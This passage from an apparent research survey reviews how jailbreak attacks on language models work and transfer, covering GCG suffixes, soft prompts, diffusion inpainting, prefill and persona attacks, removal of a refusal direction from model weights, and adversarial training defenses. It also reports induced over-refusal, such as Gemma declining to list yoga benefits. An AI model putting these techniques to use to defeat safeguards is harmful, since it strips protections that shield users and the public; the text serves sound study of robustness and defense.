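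Without a limit on the length of δ, an attacker in the linear model could make up for a transfer of 1.2% by making δ 80 times as large, provided the sign was right. Gupta and colleagues set no length limit on the soft prompts they optimized, so experiments are needed to show whether those prompts transfer.

### Soft prompts, suffixes and images

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different random seeds, and all ten reached about the same accuracy. They are the closest real counterpart to networks A and B. Pixel changes made for one classifier worked nearly as well on the others. Changes to the internal layers mostly did not transfer, with some exceptions at the earliest layer tested.

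For language models, Gupta and colleagues optimized soft prompts of 80 vectors and placed them before harmful requests. A vector of 4,096 numbers does not fit into a model that uses vectors of 5,120, so they sorted eight models into three groups by vector length and tested transfer within each group. The soft prompts almost always failed on the other models, even when they worked well on the original. The optimization was unstable, which weakens this evidence. Results on the attacked model varied greatly among five runs, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

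Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three data sets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other models as on the one they were made for.

The team then compared how the models represented the same texts. Between any two of the 13 copies, corresponding vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine above 0.9. Between independently developed models, the average was below 0.05. A second measure, CKA, compares which texts each model represents as similar, and rotating all of a model's vectors does not change it. Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on CKA. Like networks A and B, these pairs seem to have a similar internal structure but unrelated directions.

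Text attacks transferred unevenly between vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Gupta and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on two such models at a time and tried them on 14 others, without any image. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the model. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same family of language model, so some of the high rates come from models closely related to those used for optimization.

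Image attacks did not transfer between these models in the earlier work. Each model uses a component called a projector to turn an image's features into vectors for the language model, and different projectors produced very different vectors. When Gupta and colleagues optimized the projector's output vectors directly, the attacks transferred. They therefore classify image attacks as attacks on the representation. This fits the results, but to a user an image is data just as text is, and the researchers already knew that image attacks had failed to transfer when they chose this classification.

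### Model-specific and data-specific prompts

The distinction between text and representations can't explain why one text transfers better than another. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) sort prompts by how naturally they lead to a harmful reply. Let q̃(x) be the share of pairs with the prompt x among all prompt-reply pairs in human text that have a harmful reply, and let p̃(x) be the corresponding share according to a particular model.

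A prompt is data-specific if q̃(x) is high. Since developers train their models on much of the same text, p̃(x) should then be high for most models, and the prompt should transfer. A prompt is model-specific if q̃(x) is low but p̃(x) is high for one model. In the pancake example, "Grandma's Sunday breakfast, as she wrote it down for us" would naturally come before a recipe. Twenty random tokens would not, so if they make a chatbot give the recipe, the cause is probably a quirk of that chatbot. Hu and colleagues' own examples of natural attacks are requests translated into another language or rewritten in the past tense.

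Nobody can compute q̃(x), so in practice researchers judge whether a prompt is data-specific by whether it reads naturally and whether it transfers. The claim that data-specific prompts transfer is therefore partly circular. Natural wording doesn't guarantee transfer, since the AIM template is ordinary prose but worked almost every time on Vicuna and never on Llama 3.

### Filling in a prompt for a given reply

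An attacker may want to find the prompts that usually come before a certain reply. Most language models can't easily find them because they generate text from left to right. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides.

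To attack the cooking chatbot, one would write "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes" and put 64 blanks in front of it. At each of 64 steps, the model guesses the whole text, the program restores the fixed reply, and the most confident guess for a blank becomes permanent. The result is a prompt x drawn approximately from

p(x | y) = p(x, y) / p(y)

where y is the fixed reply. Lüdke and colleagues call the method inpainting, after the technique for filling in missing parts of images. It involves no gradients and no access to the target model.

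As with best-of-N, many attempts can make up for a low chance of success on each one. Let α be the probability that a single prompt works on the target. The main experiments used 2,000 prompts per request, so an α of 0.2% would be enough for a 98% success rate.

Lüdke and colleagues also prove a lower bound on α that applies to many models at once. It assumes a common reference distribution of text, from which the diffusion model differs by at most ε₁ and the target by at most ε₂. Among the prompts that precede the fixed reply in the reference text, some share would produce a harmful answer under the reference distribution with a margin of at least ε₂. The bound says that α is at least this share minus ε₁. If the share is 5% and ε₁ is 2%, at least 3% of the generated prompts work on every target within ε₂ of the reference. However, safety training moves a model away from ordinary text on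 harmful requests. This may make ε₂ so large that the bound guarantees nothing, and then only the experiments can show whether the attack works.

### Transfer from Llama 3

Lüdke and colleagues tested 100 requests on Llama 3 8B and five other models. Three of those are versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses, including MixAT, which trains the model on both embedding-space and text attacks. The table compares attacks made for each target with attacks made for ordinary Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N and inpainting use no source model, so each has only one column.

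| Target | GCG, made for target | GCG, from Llama 3 | PAIR, made for target | PAIR, from Llama 3 | Best-of-N | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 Mini | 97% | 29% | 33% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 72% | 57% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3, circuit breakers | 8% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama 3, latent adversarial training | 20% | 0% | 14% | 12% | 6% | 98% |
| Llama 3, MixAT | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 88% |

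GCG's success rate fell by 68 points on Phi and 24 on Qwen when its suffixes were optimized on Llama 3 instead of the target model. PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary prose, lost nothing on either model. When each attack was made for its target, GCG succeeded 44% of the time and PAIR 22%, averaged over the five targets. When both were made for Llama 3, PAIR averaged 25% and GCG 22%. PAIR's three-point lead could easily be chance, but GCG's large advantage had disappeared. This helps explain why attacks written in ordinary language do comparatively well on commercial models even though GCG often does better on open ones.

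GCG's low scores on the defended models are weaker evidence about transfer. On the model with circuit breakers, suffixes made for that model worked barely more often than suffixes made for Llama 3, so the defense was the main obstacle.

Inpainting did best by far on the defended models. It had 2,000 attempts per request and PAIR had 20, but best-of-N also had 2,000 and succeeded on just 6% and 2% of requests to the two hardest targets. Each attack had 100 attempts per request on GPT-5, a commercial model from August 2025, which was allowed very little reasoning. Inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests, best-of-N on 13% and GCG suffixes from Llama 3 on 4%. Hu and colleagues also found that inpainted prompts transferred better than GCG and best-of-N on five models, including Gemma 3 12B and Zephyr 7B.

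Inpainting may also benefit from writing an entirely new prompt, while GCG keeps the harmful request and adds a suffix. When Lüdke and colleagues made the diffusion model keep a fixed opening for the prompt, the attack became weaker, in some cases because the diffusion model wrote a refusal right after that opening. Some of inpainting's advantage may therefore come from being free to reword the request, as human attackers are.

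Hu and colleagues class Best-of-N as model-specific, but it does not fit neatly into either of their two categories. Its random misspellings are not tailored to any model, yet in Lüdke and colleagues' test they worked on every request to all three undefended models. Unnatural text can evidently exploit a weakness that many models have.

### The dispute over GCG suffixes

In the GCG paper, Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on small open models, mainly Vicuna, and reported that they transferred to other models, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Later that year, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) found that suffixes optimized on Vicuna 7B were much less effective on other models.

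In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested how well adversarial triggers transfer among 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. Models trained on human preferences between answers were much more robust than models trained only to imitate example answers. The paper's preprint, titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, described the preference-trained models as extremely hard to jailbreak.

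Zou and colleagues had warned the companies before publication, so later failures on commercial chatbots could be due to the companies' fixes. Fixes can't explain failures on open models, whose weights stay the same after release. The 2023 results may instead have depended on the choice of models. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suggested this as one reason their suffixes worked so much better on OpenAI's models.

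Part of the disagreement also comes from the word "universal", which can describe a suffix that works for many requests or one that works on many models. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the first kind in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* and found that some GCG suffixes work for far more requests than others. A suffix that works for many requests on one model can still fail on every other model.

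Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined transfer between requests and between models. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four models, changing only GCG's random seed. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others, so a test with one suffix per request can easily give a misleading result. Transfer between models was asymmetric. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, the hardest of the four models to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's did on Llama, where they hardly ever succeeded.

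### Shared representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether similar models have similar weaknesses. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, sampled ten answers to each, and measured a prompt's strength by the average harmfulness score of its answers. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 that each model represented as closest to a given prompt. The similarity is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. If two lists of 100 share 50 prompts, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

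The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was also good for some dissimilar pairs, but it was never poor for highly similar ones. Similarity alone can't explain the lopsided transfer that Ball and colleagues found, because the similarity between two models is the same in both directions. Jailbreak strength might explain it, since a suffix that overcomes a well-defended model is more likely to work on one with weaker defenses.

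Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in some of the student's own refusals to preserve its refusal behavior. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, and so did new GCG suffixes optimized on the student. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. The experiment is close to a controlled test of Zou and colleagues' suggestion about Vicuna and ChatGPT, and its results support that suggestion.

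This doesn't necessarily contradict Gupta and colleagues' argument that text attacks transfer even if the models' representations are completely different. Comparing lists of neighbors ignores rotations, as CKA does, so two models can score high while their vectors point in unrelated directions. A text attack could then transfer between them while a soft prompt fails. The experiment also can't establish Angell and colleagues' conclusion that shared representations cause transfer, because imitating a teacher makes a student's behavior, as well as its representations, more like the teacher's.

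### Whether the weakness is in one model or in shared data

Inpainted prompts provide the clearest evidence of weaknesses shared across models. The diffusion model that generated them had no access to Phi, Qwen or GPT-5, so the prompts could not have exploited quirks found by probing those models. For weaknesses limited to a single model and its close relatives, the clearest evidence comes from soft prompts.

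Training data is a plausible source of the shared weakness. Lüdke and colleagues compared three diffusion models and found that those trained on more text produced prompts that worked better on the defended targets. The best one was trained on about 9 times as much text as the second and 34 times as much as the third. The amount of text may not be the only reason, because the models differed in other ways too. The third, for example, started out as an ordinary left-to-right model.

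The shared weakness could also come from safety training. If developers mostly train their models to refuse direct requests, all the models may have the same gap for prompts that lead to harmful content in other ways. Hu and colleagues made inpainting much less successful by training models on inpainted prompts, which suggests that this gap is at least part of the problem. Both explanations could be true, since a model could learn from web text how a prompt leads to a harmful answer and then never learn to refuse that kind of prompt.

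GCG suffixes exploit both weaknesses specific to one model and weaknesses that models share. Suffixes from Llama 3 succeeded on 72% of requests to Qwen, a model from another company, so they don't rely only on Llama 3's quirks. They lost more than two thirds of their success on Phi, which suffixes relying only on shared weaknesses would not have done. GCG measures its loss on one model and does not reward a suffix for working on others, so how well a suffix transfers depends largely on luck and on which model the attacker starts from.

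## Measurements inside the model: how refusal is represented and how attacks avoid it

With an open model, researchers can see how an attack changes the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the reply. Some studies only record these numbers during successful attacks, so they can find correlations but not causes. Others change the numbers and check whether the model's behavior changes too, which is evidence of a cause.

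### The refusal direction

Each token position in a model carries a list of numbers, called its activation, which starts as the token's embedding and changes with every block. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in these activations that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. At a given layer and position, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

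r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

If activations had only two numbers and the means were (5, 1) and (1, 1), r would be (4, 0). Only the first number would then distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Chat software puts a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. Arditi and colleagues computed r at each of these tokens and at each layer, then kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests. To remove the direction from the model, they subtracted each activation's component along it, at every layer and position:

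x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. This turns (5, 1) into (0, 1). To add the direction, they added r to the activations at one layer, which turns the harmless (1, 1) into (5, 1).

The team tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer once the direction was removed. When the direction was added, they also refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because both experiments intervened on the direction, they show that it helps to cause refusal.

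Anyone with a model's weights can permanently edit them to remove this direction, without computing gradients. On HarmBench requests, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers 79.2% of the time, about as often as the original model did under a GCG attack (79.5%). The edited Llama 2 7B did so 79.9% of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), but only 22.6% with its default one, so something other than this direction can probably also make Llama 2 refuse.

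### Several directions with a shared core

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking averages. The search favors a direction if removing it makes the model answer harmful requests but leaves its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and if adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

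They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions whose mixtures also control refusal. No weight in a mixture can be negative, so mixtures of two directions b₁ and b₂ include b₁ + b₂ and 3b₁ + b₂ but not b₁ − b₂, where the two would work against each other. Such a set of mixtures is called a cone. All the models tested had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, and larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family seemed to support higher-dimensional cones.

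Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later blocks mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, although each new one controlled refusal less well than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the direction found by averaging.

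Text in the prompt can affect these directions too. The team added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded a suffix for suppressing one of the independent directions. The resulting suffixes suppressed it strongly and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. GCG was still optimizing for its usual affirmative opening, so the experiment doesn't show that suppressing this direction alone was enough.

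Refusal may involve fewer separate mechanisms than directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but adding any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper also broke the activations down into simpler components and found a core shared by all the refusals, along with other components that mainly affected their style.

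### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful requests that models refuse with harmless ones that they answer, so it could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. They acknowledge that its meaning is unclear. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's message, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the last formatting token before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

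An intervention supported this distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues gave the model harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may make the model produce words typical of refusals. If so, it would push the model toward "No" whether or not the model judged the request harmful. The "No" answers are therefore weak evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm, but the "Certainly" answers are good evidence that the harmfulness direction is more than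 a refusal direction.

The distinction may also explain two results that seem to conflict. Arditi and colleagues found that a GCG-style suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B to about the level of harmless requests. They note an earlier study's finding that such suffixes hardly affected a model's representation of harmfulness. Both can be true if a suffix prevents refusal without making the request look harmless to the model.

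### How GCG suffixes capture attention

Inside each block, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier token positions to later ones. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention units that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. These units normally took most of their information from the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they took it from the suffix instead. A random suffix of the same length did not have this effect. The analysis covered only one suffix on one small model.

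*Attention Slipping* (2025) found a similar shift on a larger scale. It ran GCG for 2,000 steps on 100 requests to each of four models from different developers. On all four, attention to the request fell sharply from the start of the attack to the end. These are only measurements, so the lost attention could in principle have been a side effect of the attack rather than the reason it worked.

Ben-Tov and colleagues showed that GCG jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B depend on information flowing from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the reply. They made 1,200 suffixes and blocked this flow, and nearly all of the successful jailbreaks then failed. With the flow blocked, most suffixes lost the majority of their successes even when the researchers supplied an affirmative opening themselves, so the suffix does more than get the model to say "Sure". The researchers also copied the attention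 output at the formatting tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, and this made most of the failed attacks work.

To measure how much the suffix contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last formatting token into contributions from the different parts of the prompt. If a is the whole output and s is the suffix's contribution, the suffix's share is

(s · a) / |a|²

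and the shares of all parts add up to 1. For example, if the output is (4, 0), with (3, 1) coming from the suffix and (1, −1) from the request, the suffix's share is 12/16, or 75%, and the request's is 25%.

GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including a handwritten one that orders the model to agree and cooperate. In some layers they accounted for nearly the whole output. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to account for a larger share of the output, with a correlation of 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. The correlation also appeared when the researchers measured only attempts that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

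They then tried both strengthening and weakening the suffix's influence. To strengthen it, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens, and optimized each suffix on a single request. To weaken it, they took the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to those tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. They tested this defense on a set of prompts chosen so that about 60% succeeded without it.

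| Model | Requests that an average GCG suffix works on | Same, with the attention term | Attack success after weakening the links (60% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11% | 21% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 9% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35% | 39% | 16% |

The defense lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks by only about two percentage points at most. It targets an effect that is unusually strong in GCG suffixes, so it may be less effective against handwritten prompts that rely less on this effect.

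### Whether different attacks share a mechanism

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) collected 25 types of jailbreak, including role-play templates, formatting rules, requests split into pieces and GCG suffixes. For each type that worked well, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average change in activations when the jailbreak is added to a request. They then subtracted one type's vector from the activations while the model processed successful jailbreaks of all types.

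Subtracting a jailbreak vector left between 0% and 14% of the jailbreaks working, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57% to 71% for a random vector of the same length. The GCG vector stopped every jailbreak on all three models where the researchers tried it, even though GCG suffixes look nothing like role-play templates. Adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests produced success rates of 27% to 93%, compared with 0% to 19% for random vectors.

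Ball and colleagues read these interventions as a sign that the jailbreaks share a mechanism. But every successful jailbreak has to prevent a refusal, so each vector may contain part of the refusal direction in reverse. Subtracting the vector would then add some of the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had shown makes models refuse even harmless requests. The attacks may therefore have only their final effect in common.

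Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, concluded the opposite, that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods and trained classifiers to predict from the activation at the end of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. On methods included in training, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on two others. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing.

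However, the classifiers may only have learned to recognize which attack method a prompt uses. Methods differ greatly in how often they work. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median success rate was 4% and the best was 40%. A classifier could therefore do fairly well this way, but it would fail on an unfamiliar method even if all attacks worked the same way inside the model.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately for three attacks. DAN is a handwritten template that gives the model a persona without rules, PAIR rewords the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as a programming task. The table shows the results for successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen 2.5 7B showed similar patterns.

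| Prompt | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both during a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| DAN persona template | High | Low | High |
| PAIR rewording | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

The three attacks affect the model differently before it replies. Chua and colleagues write that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction at this stage, but their result for PAIR contradicts this. A high refusal reading just before a harmful answer is also hard to explain if a single direction decides whether the model refuses, and easier if several do.

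The table reports measurements, so it can't show that these differences caused the attacks to succeed. Chua and colleagues also trained models so that harmfulness and refusal would rise together, which cut the average success rate of four attacks on Llama by a factor of 4.7. But the training also rewarded refusals directly, which could explain some of the improvement.

They left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analyzed it, but that analysis covered a single suffix. Rewordings also differ in how they affect the harmfulness signal. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Qwen2, a detector based on that signal flagged 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect harmful text, flagged 17.8%. Many persuasive rewordings therefore left the signal intact, unlike the PAIR prompts in the table.

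### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, based on how models are trained rather than on their activations. The first is competing objectives. A chatbot learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. For example, a user might tell the cooking chatbot to play a chef who never turns down a customer, and then ask for pancakes. The chatbot would have to break character to refuse.

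The second is mismatched generalization. Models learn to understand a much wider range of web text than safety training covers, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. An attacker can exploit this by translating the request into a language that is rare in safety training, or by putting it in the past tense, so that a question about how to make pancakes becomes one about how people used to make them. Hu and colleagues gave both as examples of data-specific prompts, which tend to transfer between models.

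If this explanation is right, translation should help an attack less when safety training covers the language well. Ball and colleagues included harmful questions in Italian, which most models handle well, but did not select them as an effective attack on any of their four models. Asking in English for an answer in Italian did work well on one of them, MPT 7B. As *Minionese* (2026) points out, researchers first demonstrated the refusal direction in English, so their demonstration does not show whether a translated request activates it.

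The measurements by Chua and colleagues fit the two explanations fairly well. The persona template left the harmfulness signal high and the refusal signal low, as one would expect if another goal had taken priority. The code disguise kept both low, as if the model had not recognized the request as harmful. Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks usually lowered the harmfulness signal, but the size of the drop did not match how well an attack worked. Hiding a request among harmless writing tasks produced some of the largest drops but not the highest success rates. A villainous persona succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B with a fairly small drop.

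However, a high harmfulness reading doesn't show which explanation is correct. Ball and colleagues note that mismatched generalization could also leave the reading high, if a model has learned that a kind of request is harmful but hasn't learned to refuse it. They call their evidence on harmfulness correlational.

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) tested how a persona affects refusal by changing the model's activations directly. They computed a "compliant persona" direction by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant with those under opposite instructions. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B reduced the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. But only 42% of the replies complied, and 56% were incoherent or otherwise broken.

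Zhong and Li suppressed refusals by adding a persona direction to the model's activations at layer 20. Removing the direction at the same layer restored refusals to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. They treat this as their main evidence that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal, but removing the direction where it was added just undoes the change. Removing it at later layers is more informative, and this restored refusals to 85.9% at layer 22 but only 49.8% at layer 24, presumably because the effect had by then spread to other directions. The study shows that adding a persona direction to activations can suppress refusal, but a persona written into a prompt may not work the same way.

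### The first few tokens of the reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) offers an explanation based on the reply instead of the prompt. It compares versions of Gemma and Llama 2 with and without safety training, and finds that the training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

Suppose that before safety training, the cooking chatbot begins its answer with "Sure" 40% of the time, and half of those answers give the recipe, so it gives the recipe this way 20% of the time. If training reduces the probability of "Sure" to 0.1% and changes nothing else, the 20% falls to 0.05%. The chatbot now looks safe, but anyone who can get it to begin with "Sure" still has a 50% chance of getting the recipe.

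This is why GCG can use a fixed opening as its target, and why attackers succeed so often when an interface lets them write the start of the reply. Such a prefill attack can work even when the model recognizes the request as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) built a monitor from the internal harmfulness signal. Under a prefill attack, it caught every harmful request and flagged no harmless ones.

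Turning that signal into refusals was harder. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness direction in Qwen 2.5 1.5B during the reply, the best settings restored refusals for 71% to 83% of harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless ones. Stronger settings made the model's output collapse.

The harmfulness signal also persists well into the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful replies partway through with the formatting tokens that normally come before a reply. Harmfulness was much easier to read from the activations at these tokens than at the ordinary words around them, and it became easier to read further into the reply.

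Training can make safety less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training discourages each token of an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, this measure averaged 9.0 across three models with the paper's staged method and 3.3 with a standard method. The models trained in stages also resisted prefill attacks better, although the staged training may have changed more than the depth of the effect.

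Shallow safety training can't be the whole explanation for GCG's success. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that adding a GCG suffix to a prefill attack often made it more effective than the prefill alone. If the suffix worked only by producing an affirmative opening, it should not have helped when the prefill already supplied one.

### Whether rewording leaves a trained region

These findings could fit a geometric picture in which safety training teaches a model to refuse within a region of familiar requests. In this picture, a person who rewords a request moves it out of the region without having to find an exact wording, whereas GCG leaves the request inside the region and has to find a precise change that cancels the refusal.

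Whether a move takes a request out of the refusal region depends on the region's shape. Any large enough move would leave a small, enclosed region. If the region instead covered everything on one side of a flat boundary, the direction of the move would matter. In 4,096 dimensions, a random move of length 10 typically shifts the activation by only about 10/64, or 0.16, along any particular direction, so a request 3 units inside the boundary would stay inside. A move of length 3 straight toward the boundary would reach it.

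Experiments with random changes fit the flat boundary better. Arditi and colleagues found that random suffixes left the refusal direction strong, and Ball and colleagues found that random vectors produced far fewer jailbreaks than jailbreak vectors did. So a change usually has to go in a suitable direction. But a person's rewording isn't random, and ordinary language may offer many suitable directions.

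*LatentBreak* (2025) provides evidence against this picture. It plotted the activations of jailbreak prompts in two dimensions for Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. GCG, the template with random search, and AutoDAN all moved harmful prompts a long way, into tight clusters nearer to the harmless ones. The paper's own attack, which replaces individual words with natural substitutes, succeeded while hardly moving the prompts.

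The paper calls this analysis preliminary and suggests that the other attacks may move prompts further partly by making them much longer. Its word substitutions also used feedback from the model's activations, so they were more like precise disturbances than casual rewording. Chua and colleagues' measurements support the overall account for PAIR and CodeAttack, which made requests register as less harmful, but not for the persona template, where the request still registered as harmful.

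Behavioral tests in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) give some idea of how common successful natural prompts are. GPT-2 continued harmful requests with up to 30 tokens of ordinary text, without training for the task or information about the target model. Averaged over six models, a single continuation worked 33% of the time, and at least one of 100 worked 79% of the time. A single GCG suffix worked 86% of the time but took about 15 minutes to make, while GPT-2 wrote each continuation in under a tenth of a second.

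Many natural continuations evidently work on these models, so an attacker can find one with little targeting. The models may have answered some of the requests without any attack, which would inflate the figures. The study also didn't measure activations, so its results don't show whether the successful continuations moved them outside the region covered by training or prevented refusal in some other way.

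### The possibility that gradient attacks are under-optimized

A rival explanation, which doesn't require such a region, is that gradient attacks do worse simply because their search methods and objectives are still poor. If so, better algorithms would close the gap. Several of the interventions support this. When Wollschläger and colleagues changed GCG's loss to target an independent refusal direction, GCG found suffixes that suppressed that direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues' attention term made suffixes work on almost twice as many requests on Gemma and more than four times as many on Llama 3.1, with no extra computation. Functional homotopy and REINFORCE had already found successful attacks that ordinary GCG missed. None of the measurements has shown an internal change that templates can produce but suffixes cannot.

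Both explanations could be partly right. Working natural prompts may be common enough for people to find by trial and error, while working suffixes are plentiful but hard for current optimizers to find. Under-optimization does not easily explain why GCG suffixes made for Llama 3 lost much of their success on Phi and Qwen while PAIR's prompts lost none, because a stronger optimizer would still target a single model.

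One could test the two explanations by choosing suffixes and rewordings that succeed equally often on one model and trying them on several unrelated models. If rewordings work because they fall outside the region that most developers' safety training covers, they should transfer better than the suffixes. If poor optimization is the only problem, both should transfer about equally well.

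## Training experiments: what embedding-space adversarial training protects against

If chatbots answer reworded requests because their safety training never covered such wording, developers can try adding attacks to the training. In adversarial training, an optimizer attacks the model at every step, and the model is then trained to resist that attack. The attack can be text or a perturbation of the embeddings. Perturbations need far less computation, but they are useful only if a model that resists them also resists text that someone could type.

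### The training objective

Each training example contains a harmful request x, a harmful reply y and a refusal r. Let e(x) stand for the embeddings of the request. The attacker adds a vector of length at most ε to each embedding, and chooses these vectors, together called δ, to make the harmful reply as probable as possible:

δ* = the δ that maximizes log p(y | e(x) + δ)

The training then adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average over all examples of

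log p(y | e(x) + δ*) − log p(r | e(x) + δ*)

The first term, the away loss, falls as the harmful reply becomes less probable, and the second, the toward loss, falls as the refusal becomes more probable. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the attacker maximizes the loss and the training minimizes it.

Suppose the perturbation makes the cooking chatbot start to give the pancake recipe with probability 0.6 and refuse with probability 0.1. The two terms are −0.5 and 2.3, which add up to 1.8. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.8, the terms become −3.0 and 0.2, and the total falls to −2.8. A chatbot could also reach a low total by refusing everything, so most versions add a third term that rewards good answers to harmless requests.

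Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trace embedding-space adversarial training to work on BERT and similar models from around 2020. Researchers perturbed those models' embeddings mostly to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to stop attackers. In 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tried adversarial training against jailbreaks, but used a fixed set of harmful prompts instead of adapting them to the model, and had little success.

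### R2D2: training on GCG

Mazeika and colleagues got better results in 2024 by computing the attacks during training. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), trains a model on GCG suffixes. A full GCG attack takes about 20 minutes, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them a little at a time. At each training step, they drew eight prompts from the pool, ran five GCG steps on each against the current model, and then updated the model's weights. Every 50 training steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

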